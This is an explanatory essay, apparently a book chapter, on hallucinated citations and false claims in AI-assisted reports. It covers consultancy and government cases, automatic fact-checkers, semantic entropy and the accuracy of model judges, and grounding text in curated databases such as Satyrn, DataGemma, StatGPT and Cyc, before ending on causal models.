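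In November 2026, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reported that GPTZero had flagged 15 of 89 citations in a paper on AI in African farming, which Accenture had produced with IE University in Spain, and 16 of 156 in two research papers that Accenture employees had posted online. The headline calls all 31 "fake", but by GPTZero's definition they include real publications cited with the wrong title, date or author.

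Some of the farming paper's claims were wrong too. It said AI had detected a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but GPTZero said the cited study was about African cocoa. Accenture promised a corrected version. It blamed "human error" and said it had found no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. IE University said its authors were reviewing the sources. A co-founder of GPTZero said the great majority of the errors fit the pattern of AI hallucination, according to 中新经纬's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026).

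Governments have also cited nonexistent sources in documents they wrote themselves. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy in April 2026 after the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references didn't exist. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated references without checking them. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

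GPTZero has a commercial interest in findings like these, but the *Financial Times* verified the findings about KPMG and PwC and examined examples from the Accenture paper. Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* notes the verification of the KPMG findings.

Establishing that AI caused the errors is harder. The researcher Toby Murray pointed out in May 2026 that ordinary citation tools such as Google Scholar also make mistakes. GPTZero classifies misspellings, numbering errors and incomplete web addresses as human errors. One PwC report contains a more direct clue, a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. But the tag shows only that someone found the page through ChatGPT, which would be harmless if they then read it. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the AI system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

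### Courts, journals and the missing error rate

Courts have seen many more cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. A database of court decisions about hallucinated material, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025. Courts may find so many partly because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check each other's citations, while few readers of a consultancy report have any such motive.

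Peer review doesn't reliably catch fake references either. GPTZero found more than 100 hallucinated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. An analysis by *Nature* suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid AI-generated references (Naddaf and Quill, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*). Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found one by accident. Google Scholar sent an alert that a dental journal had cited Cabanac's work, but Cabanac didn't recognize the reference.

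These cases don't show how often reports contain such errors. GPTZero chooses reports to examine through an automated search for suspicious citations, so they are probably much worse than average. Many firms also use AI without anyone having found a problem. Raconteur cites a survey from early 2026 in which over three quarters of the members of the UK's Management Consultancies Association had integrated AI into their systems. But there may also be many bad reports that nobody has checked. To estimate a rate, someone would have to check a random sample of reports.

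GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS and found hallucinated citations in about 50, or roughly 1%. That figure leaves out real references that don't support the claims they are cited for, which are far more common than invented ones in tests of deep research agents.

Most of the known cases involve fake references, at least partly because anyone can show that a reference is fake by searching for its title.

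### Checking a report claim by claim

A more thorough check covers every factual claim, with or without a citation. Most automatic checkers follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims. "The desalination plant at Port Ellery opened in 2021 and cost €80 million" contains two, and only the second is false.
2. Make each claim self-contained. "Ana Ruiz is its director" becomes "Ana Ruiz is the director of the desalination plant at Port Ellery". Otherwise a search for evidence has no way of knowing which plant the sentence is about.
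3. Find evidence, in a fixed collection of documents or on the web.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict, such as supported, contradicted or uncertain.

Mistakes at any step can spoil the result, such as leaving the date out of the claim about Ruiz.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized this approach. It splits model-written biographies into short facts and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google published SAFE, in which a language model rewrites each fact so it makes sense on its own, sends several queries to Google Search and judges whether the results support the fact. SAFE can check subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, and it cost about a twentieth as much as paying people for the same work.

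In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more recent checker for whole reports. It divides a report into parts and extracts statements about things like numbers, events, dates, places and people. For each statement, an agent running on GPT-5 mini searches the web for up to 30 turns. The agent is also given the surrounding text and the original research task to help it interpret the statement. It labels the statement right if the evidence supports it, wrong if the evidence contradicts it, and unknown if there isn't enough evidence.

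The researchers ran the checker on 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems, all from the second half of 2025. The table gives averages per report for six of the systems. The last column is calculated from the others.

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 4.8% |
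| OpenAI | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 10.8% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 14.8% |

A larger share of DeepSeek's statements were wrong than Gemini's. DeepSeek had the fewest wrong statements per report, but its reports were also the shortest. Wang and colleagues relied on the count per report when they judged DeepSeek strong at avoiding false claims.

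For every system, unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones. An unknown statement may be invented, or it may be a true but obscure fact that the agent couldn't find. The researchers' headline score is the share of statements that the checker labels right, so both count as failures.

This kind of checker can miss errors in two ways. It can find the same bad page that the report relied on, so a search that returns the contractor's website would confirm the €80 million figure. It also selects statements that a web search can settle, so it would check whether water bills in Port Ellery fell by 12% but would probably skip the conclusion that desalination was the reason.

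### Agreement across repeated answers

Some methods check for errors without consulting a source. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. The idea is that a model will give a different answer each time if it is guessing.

A language model first sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "It cost €110 million" and "The price was 110 million euros" go in the same group. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

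semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose a model is asked ten times how much the Port Ellery plant cost. Five answers mean €110 million, three mean €80 million and two mean €95 million. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03.

| Ten answers about the cost | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All €110 million, in ten different wordings | 0 |
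| Five €110 million, three €80 million, two €95 million | 1.03 |
| Ten different amounts | 2.30 |
| All €80 million | 0 |

The first row shows why the method compares meanings. Entropy calculated over the exact wordings would be 2.30, as high as for ten different amounts, even though the model gave the same answer every time. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. For entropy that ignored meaning, the figure was about 69%.

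The last row shows the method's main weakness. The plant cost €110 million, but a model that has learned the false figure well repeats it every time and gets a perfect score of zero. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect arbitrary errors that change from one attempt to the next. Errors from contaminated text and out-of-date facts often stay the same across attempts. Hexiang Tan and colleagues found in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or more. The method may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

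Web search creates a similar problem, because ten runs that open the contractor's page will all give €80 million. A second model helps only if it learned from different text or finds different pages.

### How often model judges are wrong

Nearly all of these checks depend on a language model's judgment. Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements. Their checker agreed with the experts on 73% of them, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as one category. Earlier, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Hirsch and colleagues' procedure for tracing errors did about as well.

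The human labels contain errors too. Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 of the disputed statements in *DeepResearchEval* and agreed with the checker on 14. In a sample of 100 disputed facts, Jerry Wei and colleagues judged SAFE right on 76 and the human raters right on 19.

If the checker in *DeepResearchEval* and the experts were always right when they agreed, the checker would be right about 92% of the time (73% + 0.7 × 27%) and the experts about 81%. Both figures are probably too high, since the checker and the experts can agree on a wrong answer. The checker was judged right in 14 of 20 disagreements, which is also weak evidence that it is better than the experts. If the two were equally good, the checker would do at least that well about 6% of the time by chance, and a reviewer who works with a language model may favor a language model's verdicts.

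Nandan Thakur and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such an effect when they had people and GPT-4o judge whether passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them. People who worked from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time, while people who started from its label and could change it agreed with it 72% of the time. Some of the second group may have been right to defer to GPT-4o, since an independent judge agreed with it more than with the original human assessors. Either way, a person who has seen the model's label no longer provides a fully independent check.

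Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, five of them false, and a checker judges both true and false claims correctly 90% of the time. On average it flags 4.5 of the false claims and 9.5 of the true ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are mistaken. If it is right only 73% of the time, it flags about 4 false claims and 26 true ones.

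The checker can still save a lot of work. With 90% accuracy, someone who reviews the 14 flagged claims will see nearly all the errors, and only about 0.6% of the unflagged claims are false. But a publisher that deletes every flagged claim would remove about two true claims for each false one.

### What readers and reviewers notice

Confident writing can make it harder for human reviewers to catch errors. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

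Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. People who read the model's usual explanations trusted the answers too much. Longer explanations increased their trust further, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. A long report with few hedges has both features that made people too trusting.

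Experienced professionals can also miss a model's errors. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem in which the spreadsheet was misleading unless they also read the interview notes carefully. About 84% of those who worked without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Current models would probably do better on that problem, but the result is still relevant to problems they get wrong, because the consultants had all the information they needed to notice the mistake.

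People also miss many errors in other people's work. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent them to about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found fewer than three errors per paper on average, and training helped only slightly. Most were errors of method, which are harder to spot than a missing reference but resemble the faulty conclusions that automatic checkers tend to skip.

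Errors may also become harder to notice as they become rarer. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These rates may not apply to reading, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty claims could easily start to skim.

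This suggests that a reviewer should open the sources, starting with those for the claims that the conclusions depend on. A reviewer who reads only for plausibility would catch few of the false statements in these reports, since most of them were plausible.

### Is unchecked model research like relying on newspapers?

Some writers defend taking most of the facts in an article from a model's research and writing the text in their own words, even when they don't know how many of those facts anyone has checked against primary sources. They argue that this is no different in kind from taking facts from newspapers, which most writers do without tracing each one to its source. In their view, a current model may hallucinate more than a good newspaper errs, but it is less likely to choose true facts in order to mislead.

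Critics reply that a newspaper has checks that a model lacks. Its editors look for confirmation, a reporter who makes things up can lose their job, and the paper has a reputation to protect. Readers also know roughly how a news story can go wrong, for example through a one-sided choice of interviews, and can allow for it, but they have much less idea where a model will go wrong. Some critics would therefore prefer a true but slanted story to one with subtle falsehoods in an authoritative tone.

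Defenders and critics also disagree about what a single discovered error means. Defenders see one mistake to correct, while critics see evidence that the process lets such mistakes through, so there are probably more, and fixing them one at a time won't make the article reliable. The way errors cluster in deep research reports supports the critics on this point, because one bad note can produce several false claims.

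Readers can learn something from an article based on model research, although some critics say they learn nothing. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and model research is nine times as likely to include the claim if it is true as if it is false. After seeing the claim in the article, the reader should be 90% confident in it. Ignoring the article can still be sensible if it would take hours to find out which tenth of such claims is false.

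The comparison with newspapers should also account for the fact that a model searching the web often gets its facts from newspapers. If an article is right about 97% of its facts and the model reports 95% of them faithfully, only about 92% reach the reader intact, unless the model compares several sources and catches some of the errors. The difference in how likely a given statement is to be true is therefore one of degree, and it will shrink as models improve. The critics' argument about accountability is stronger, because a newspaper takes responsibility for the facts in its stories when it publishes them, while nobody is accountable for a model's findings until a person checks them and takes responsibility.

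## Taking facts from curated databases

Checking a finished report is slow, and both people and models miss errors. An alternative is to take the facts from a curated database, a structured collection that named people or institutions define, check and update. Official statistics and land registers are examples. With such a database, someone has taken responsibility for each value before the model writes the report.

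In the usual design, the database supplies the values, ordinary software selects them and does the arithmetic, and the language model only turns the results into prose. The software returns the same number whenever it gets the same request and the same data. If the database has no value, the software can return nothing instead of a guess.

Taking facts from curated databases would fix most of the Port Ellery paragraph. A register of public works would give the plant's cost as €110 million, and a dated staff record would give the current director. If no table contained the plant's share of the town's drinking water, the model would have no figure to write. The claim that desalination made water cheaper is causal, so looking up more values would not settle it.

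### When a model supplies official statistics itself

In *StatGPT* (2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues tested how well general-purpose models report official figures. They asked ChatGPT 25 times for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT was right 34% of the time when they made ten requests in one conversation, and 17% of the time when they made ten in separate conversations. They gave it a copy of the publication for the other five requests, and it was right only 14% of the time.

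The percentages must refer to something smaller than whole tables, probably single figures, since ten tables can't be 34% correct. Each table should contain 56 figures. Five tables are too few to show that supplying the publication reduced accuracy, but supplying it clearly didn't solve the problem. Some of the wrong figures may have been right in an earlier issue, because the IMF revises its estimates for past years as well as its forecasts. A reader would have trouble spotting a wrong figure, whether it was outdated or had never been right. Tebrake and colleagues call the wrong figures "dangerously 'reasonable'", and a growth rate of 1.9% does look as plausible as one of 1.6%.

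Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes another test in which repeating a question produced different answers. Google's chatbot and its search agent also gave different answers from each other in the summer, but their answers matched when the testers tried again in September. Matching answers are an improvement for users, but both could still be wrong.

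### Satyrn, from request to report

Satyrn, a system from Northwestern University, does not let the language model choose the data or do the arithmetic. Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Satyrn*. *Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, an earlier draft by the same team, shows how the method handles a request for a report on how Oregon ranks among US states by median wildfire size.

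1. **The data description.** For each dataset, a person writes a "ring", which lists the things in the data, their properties and the links between them. Here the things are states and wildfires, and a fire's size is a property measured in acres. Each property also has a type. A fire's size and its identification number are both numbers, but only the size has a type that permits arithmetic, so the software won't average the identification numbers.
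2. **The report plan.** The user specifies a ranking report, Oregon and the median fire size. A "blueprint" for ranking reports lists what every such report needs, including the state's rank, the number of states and the top three.
3. **The analyses.** The software fills in a template for each item, translates it into a database query and runs it. To find the rank, it groups the fires by state, takes the median of each group, sorts the states and numbers them.
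4. **The factual statements.** The software puts each result into a ready-made sentence. Oregon is ranked 4 by median fire size, there are 50 states, and the top three are Alaska (969 acres), Nevada (427 acres) and Idaho (316.7 acres).
5. **The text.** A language model receives these sentences with instructions about the kind of report, and writes it.

A blueprint works with any dataset that has a ring and the right kinds of property, so someone who describes a new dataset can immediately use all the existing report types.

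The last step can still introduce errors. The sample report begins by putting Oregon fourth for "average fire size", although the software had ranked the states by median. Most readers would read "average" as the mean, which can be very different from the median. If five fires burned 1, 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 acres, the median is 2 acres and the mean is about 201.

The analyses can also be wrong if someone sets up a template badly. The earlier draft includes a diagram of the plan for ranking Idaho. Read literally, the plan discards every other state's fires before ranking the states, which would put Idaho first regardless of the data. This may be only a mistake in the diagram, but a real query with that fault would run without an error message.

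### How Satyrn compared with models given the same data

Sterbentz and colleagues generated 200 reports with more than 3,200 claims, using eight datasets on subjects such as health care, housing and criminal justice. Each report was a ranking, a comparison of two periods, or a comparison with a benchmark value. Two of the researchers labeled every claim in each report as factual, refuted by the data, or confabulated, meaning that nobody could infer it from the data.

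The researchers compared Satyrn with GPT-4 working from memory and with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, in which GPT-4 received the data files and wrote its own code to analyze them. Another version of Satyrn gave the model tables of results instead of sentences. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B are smaller models with published weights.

| Method | Model | Factual | Refuted | Confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
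| No data | GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Code Interpreter | GPT-4 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Satyrn, tables | Mistral-7B | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| Satyrn, tables | Mixtral-8x7B | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| Satyrn, tables | GPT-4 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Satyrn, sentences | Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Satyrn, sentences | Mixtral-8x7B | 86% | 3% | 10% |
| Satyrn, sentences | GPT-4 | 86% | 1% | 13% |

Most of GPT-4's improvement came from having fixed code do the analysis, which raised the factual share from 57% to 83%. Giving it sentences instead of tables added only three more points. The sentences helped Mistral-7B much more, raising its share from 55% to 89%. A small model can apparently repeat a clear sentence accurately even if it often misreads a table.

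When GPT-4 was given the data as sentences, 1% of its claims contradicted the data and 13% went beyond it. *Fact and Fluency*, an anonymous draft on a closely related method, found almost the same pattern in 194 reports, with 2.5% of claims refuted and 13.8% confabulated. So correct inputs nearly eliminated wrong numbers, and most of the remaining errors were things the models added. Software could look for these additions by comparing the finished text with the list of statements, which is easier than searching the web for evidence.

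The comparison with Code Interpreter is uneven. It covers only five datasets because the other three were too large for Code Interpreter. The researchers also used facts that Satyrn produced to judge every report. They checked the data by hand when a competing report disagreed with Satyrn, but an error in Satyrn's analysis could have passed as correct in Satyrn's reports. Models have become much better at writing code since 2024, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

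### DataGemma: looking up figures during or before writing

Satyrn accepts only fixed-form requests for predefined report types. Google's DataGemma models instead generate their own queries to Data Commons, a Google project that combines more than 250 billion data points of public statistics from census bureaus, the United Nations, health ministries and other bodies. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two designs.

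In one design, whenever the model writes a statistic, it also writes a question describing that statistic, such as what share of the world's energy came from renewables in 2021. Other software picks out the quantity, place and date, matches them to entries in Data Commons and fetches the value. The reader sees this value beside the model's own number. Because the model has already written the surrounding sentence, the text may still say that a rate rose when the retrieved values show that it fell.

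In the other design, a small model first turns the user's request into a list of questions. The software fetches a table for each question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the answer from the request and all the tables. It can base its argument on the data, but the input is long, averaging 38,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and reaching 348,000 in one case.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tried both designs on 101 requests they had written. When the larger model looked up figures while writing, the Data Commons value was right 59% of the time and the model's own number 17% of the time. For the smaller model, the figures were 58% and 5%. Although Data Commons is a trusted source, its values were often wrong for the sentence, mainly because the software returned a related statistic when it couldn't find or didn't recognize the one described.

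When the tables came first, about 99% of the statistics in the answers were accurate. This figure measures whether Gemini copied correctly from the tables it received, not whether they were the right tables. Only 72% to 76% of the conclusions drawn from the numbers were correct and supported. One answer, for example, cited a median age of 35 as evidence that a place had many young professionals and families.

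Coverage was the biggest limitation. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers used statistics from Data Commons, mostly because Data Commons lacked the data or the small model generated incomplete or incorrect questions. Data Commons also covers the United States much better than other countries, for which local data are scarce. A European town like Port Ellery would probably have few entries.

### Models that write database queries

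A model can also write queries directly, usually in SQL, the standard language for databases. This lets it use every table and combination of tables without anyone preparing a template, but it has to choose the right tables, join them correctly and apply the right filters. If it joins a table of towns to a table of monthly water bills and adds up the populations, it will count each town's population once for each month of bills.

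Tests of this skill run the model's query and compare the result with that of a reference query. BIRD, which Jinyang Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. GPT-4 answered about 55% correctly at the time, compared with about 93% for people. Spider 2.0, from Fangyu Lei and colleagues (2024), is closer to work inside companies, where a database may have more than a thousand columns. An agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21% of its tasks, at a time when scores on BIRD had reached 73%. Newer models should do considerably better on both, but the gap between the tests suggests that a high score on tidy databases may not carry over to a large, badly documented one.

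The IMF's StatGPT uses a narrower version of this approach. The model translates a request into a structured query to a statistical agency's own interface, and the software returns the published value. Tebrake and colleagues write that this retrieves the exact published figures "every time". But the figure can be exact even when the query was not the one the user needed. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) gives the example of a request for some growth and inflation indicators for the G7. Twenty sources could supply them, from the World Bank to national statistics offices, and each has several measures. Growth could mean gross domestic product or gross domestic income, and there are several price indexes for inflation.

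For this reason, Tebrake and colleagues ask agencies to publish better descriptions of their data as well as open interfaces. As a workaround, they suggest that people using ordinary chatbots start with a broad question, narrow it to one dataset and only then ask for the figure. In the longer term, they want a global index of official statistics that AI systems can use.

In September 2025, Google released software that lets assistants query Data Commons through the Model Context Protocol, and the US Census Bureau has published a similar tool for its own data. These tools make official figures easier to reach, but the assistant still has to use them and pick the right series.

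### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. Each link has three parts, such as (Port Ellery plant, director, Piet Hansen), and can include details such as a start date and a source. Software can follow several links in a row, for example from a water board to the plants it owns and then to each plant's director.

A graph suits names, dates, ownership and other relationships, while ordinary tables are often more convenient for long series of numbers. The two can also be combined. Data Commons, for example, stores its statistics as a graph with more than 2.5 trillion links. A graph makes it easier to track which Port Ellery a fact is about, because each place has its own identifier. But the software still has to match the words in a request to the right identifier, and a missing link is ambiguous. If the graph lists no director, the post may be vacant, or nobody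 may have entered the name.

### A correct figure in the wrong sentence

Suppose a report needs Port Ellery's average unemployment rate for 2024. The town has a labor force of 4,000, of whom 352 are out of work and looking for a job, so the rate is 8.8%. The statistics office's database contains these four values, all of them correct:

| Entry | Value | Problem if the report calls it Port Ellery's unemployment rate in 2024 |
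|---|---|---|
| Port Ellery town, survey, 2024 average | 8.8% | None |
| Ellery district, survey, 2024 average | 6.0% | Wrong place: the district includes richer towns inland |
| Port Ellery town, survey, July 2024 | 6.5% | Wrong date: hotels hire extra staff in summer |
| Port Ellery town, benefit claimants, 2024 average | 3.2% | Wrong definition: 192 claimants as a share of 6,000 working-age residents |

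If the software matches "Port Ellery" to the district, the report will give the rate as 6.0% and cite the statistics office. The link works, the page is relevant and the number is on it. The mistake becomes more serious if the report then compares that figure with the town's 2021 rate of 9.0%. Unemployment would seem to have fallen by a third since the plant opened, when the town's rate had hardly changed.

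Errors from picking the wrong entry can easily outnumber the others. Suppose the software picks the right entry 90% of the time, the database is right 99% of the time, and the model copies the value correctly 99% of the time. If these are independent, about 88% of the figures will be right. Roughly ten of the twelve errors in every hundred figures will come from picking the wrong entry, so cleaning the database further would barely help.

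Keeping the place, period and definition attached to each value through to the finished text, as Satyrn's sentences partly do, would help more. The software could then withhold any figure whose labels don't match the request. This would lower DataGemma's coverage even further, but in a factual report a missing figure is usually better than a mismatched one, such as the unemployment rate for a neighboring district.

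### Revisions, errors and the cost of upkeep

A database entry can also be right for one purpose and out of date for another. Statistics offices revise growth and employment figures as more information comes in. A report on the economy today should normally use the latest revision, but a report on why a government acted as it did in 2021 may need the figures ministers had at the time. A back-test also needs the figures available at the time, because later revisions contain information that no forecaster had. Databases that overwrite old values no longer contain these earlier figures.

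Errors in the data carry over into the text. Sterbentz and colleagues acknowledge that Satyrn will write a report from flawed data just as it does from good data. But someone who finds an error can correct it once in the database, and every later report will have the right figure.

All of this work needs funding. A ring is fairly cheap because it adds labels to an existing database, but Data Commons has taken years of work to track down the assumptions behind public datasets and convert the data to a common format. Commercially important subjects and rich countries are likely to get this attention first, although it would help models most with obscure facts.

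Many sentences in a report don't correspond to any database entry. A database can hold the date of a minister's resignation, but probably not a fair account of the reasons for it. The nearest equivalent for such accounts is a curated collection of documents, which the model has to interpret as well as retrieve.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers have unusually good curated databases, with editors who mark which cases are no longer good law. Two big providers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, connected language models to theirs. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of the resulting tools between March and May 2024 on 202 preregistered questions.

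A response counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without a source. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
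|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI had the most selective collection, about 90,000 resources written by the company's own lawyers. This limited what it could answer but didn't make its answers more reliable than the other tools' answers.

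The cited documents were usually real. In one answer, Lexis+ AI treated the case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned it. Westlaw's tool described *Robers v. United States* as establishing the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. In another answer, it presented a defendant's statement as the court's finding. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

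Magesh and colleagues traced the hallucinations to several causes, which often occurred together. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more than Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to contain a false statement.

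The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday legal research. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and today's tools are probably better. The study is still good evidence that a trustworthy collection doesn't guarantee a trustworthy answer. LexisNexis counted a citation as free of hallucination if it linked to a real document, a narrow definition that the answer about *Arturo D.* meets.

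### Cyc and the case for hand-built knowledge

Databases and most knowledge graphs hold particular facts, but Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, holds mainly general rules about the world. Its staff wrote these rules by hand in a logical language. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models need to be paired with a system of this kind, because models learn to produce plausible text and don't reason reliably about what it means.

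They think that ordinary knowledge graphs are too simple for the job. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king, but not one mother. People know this from common sense. To handle such differences, Cyc needs a logic that can express statements about all members of a group, about what people believe, and about other statements.

In one example, a person watches their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to infer whether the person is smiling. It combines rules such as these: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. The main advantage is that Cyc can show every step and the source of every rule, so a person can find the one that failed. A language model's explanation of its answer is not guaranteed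 to show the steps and sources behind that answer.

Most of the rules are only usually true, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge, so a long chain of them can lead to a wrong answer. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if Cyc has a rule that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, it will apply that rule first to someone who lives there.

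Lenat and Marcus suggest several ways to combine language models with systems like Cyc. Cyc could check a model's statements for contradictions, or generate millions of true sentences for training. A model could also translate English into Cyc's language, which would speed up the writing of rules. When they had GPT-3 translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object on a certain date, the result looked nearly right but represented the date as touching the object. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, though someone would still have to check the rules.

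The main objection to Cyc is that the project cost a great deal and fell far short of its aims. In *Cyc*, Liu counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or about $7 a rule, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. According to a passage from Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and to run its own scientific experiments, but this never happened. Marcus, in his tribute *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, concedes that many people who know of the project consider it a failure.

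*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) shares much of Lenat and Marcus's criticism of language models, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It suggests that other researchers may have taken so little from Cyc because it is closed. Lenat and Marcus themselves write that Cyc is often too slow and that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough.

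Cyc could be useful for checking reports without being a general intelligence, so Liu's criticism doesn't settle whether it is. But Lenat and Marcus report no measurements of how much Cyc improves a language model's accuracy, whereas Satyrn and DataGemma have been tested on a small scale. Cyc is also not well suited to catching the most common errors in reports. Common-sense knowledge could expose an impossible date, such as a director taking office before being born, but it is little help in determining whether a plant cost €80 million or €110 million. Cyc consults outside databases and the web for facts like that.

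## Causal models and what they add to an analysis

A report's conclusion can be wrong even when every value in it comes from a curated database, as in the Port Ellery paragraph, which credits the desalination plant with the fall in water bills. To find such an error, someone has to set out what affects what and work out what the figures would be if the supposed cause had no effect. A causal model is a way of writing this down so that others can check it.

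### True figures and a false conclusion

Take an invented report on a job programme, which compares 1,000 participants with 1,000 people who didn't take part:

> A year later, 74% of participants were in work, compared with 51% of the others. The programme therefore raised employment by 23 percentage points.

Both percentages are right. But when the programme began, 80% of participants lived in the stronger of two regions, where jobs are easier to find, compared with 20% of non-participants.

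| Region | Participants | In work | Others | In work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 800 | 640 (80%) | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Weaker | 200 | 100 (50%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 510 (51%) |

Within each region, participants are only 5 points ahead. The other 18 points come from where people lived. Participants were 60 points more likely to live in the stronger region, where people are 30 points more likely to have a job whether or not they took part in the programme (0.6 × 30 = 18).

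A fact-checker with access to the employment records would find both percentages correct. But a government that relied on the report and extended the programme to 10,000 similar people would expect 2,300 extra jobs and get about 500.

### Equations, graphs and the do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes the structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. The equation shows how the variable's value depends on its direct causes and on background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For the job programme, the equations are:

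- region = *f*₁(*u*₁)
- programme = *f*₂(region, *u*₂)
- employment = *f*₃(region, programme, *u*₃)

Each *u* stands for everything else that matters, such as a person's health. The equations only work from right to left. An equation for a symptom can't be rearranged to give the disease, as it could in ordinary algebra, because treating the symptom doesn't cure the disease.

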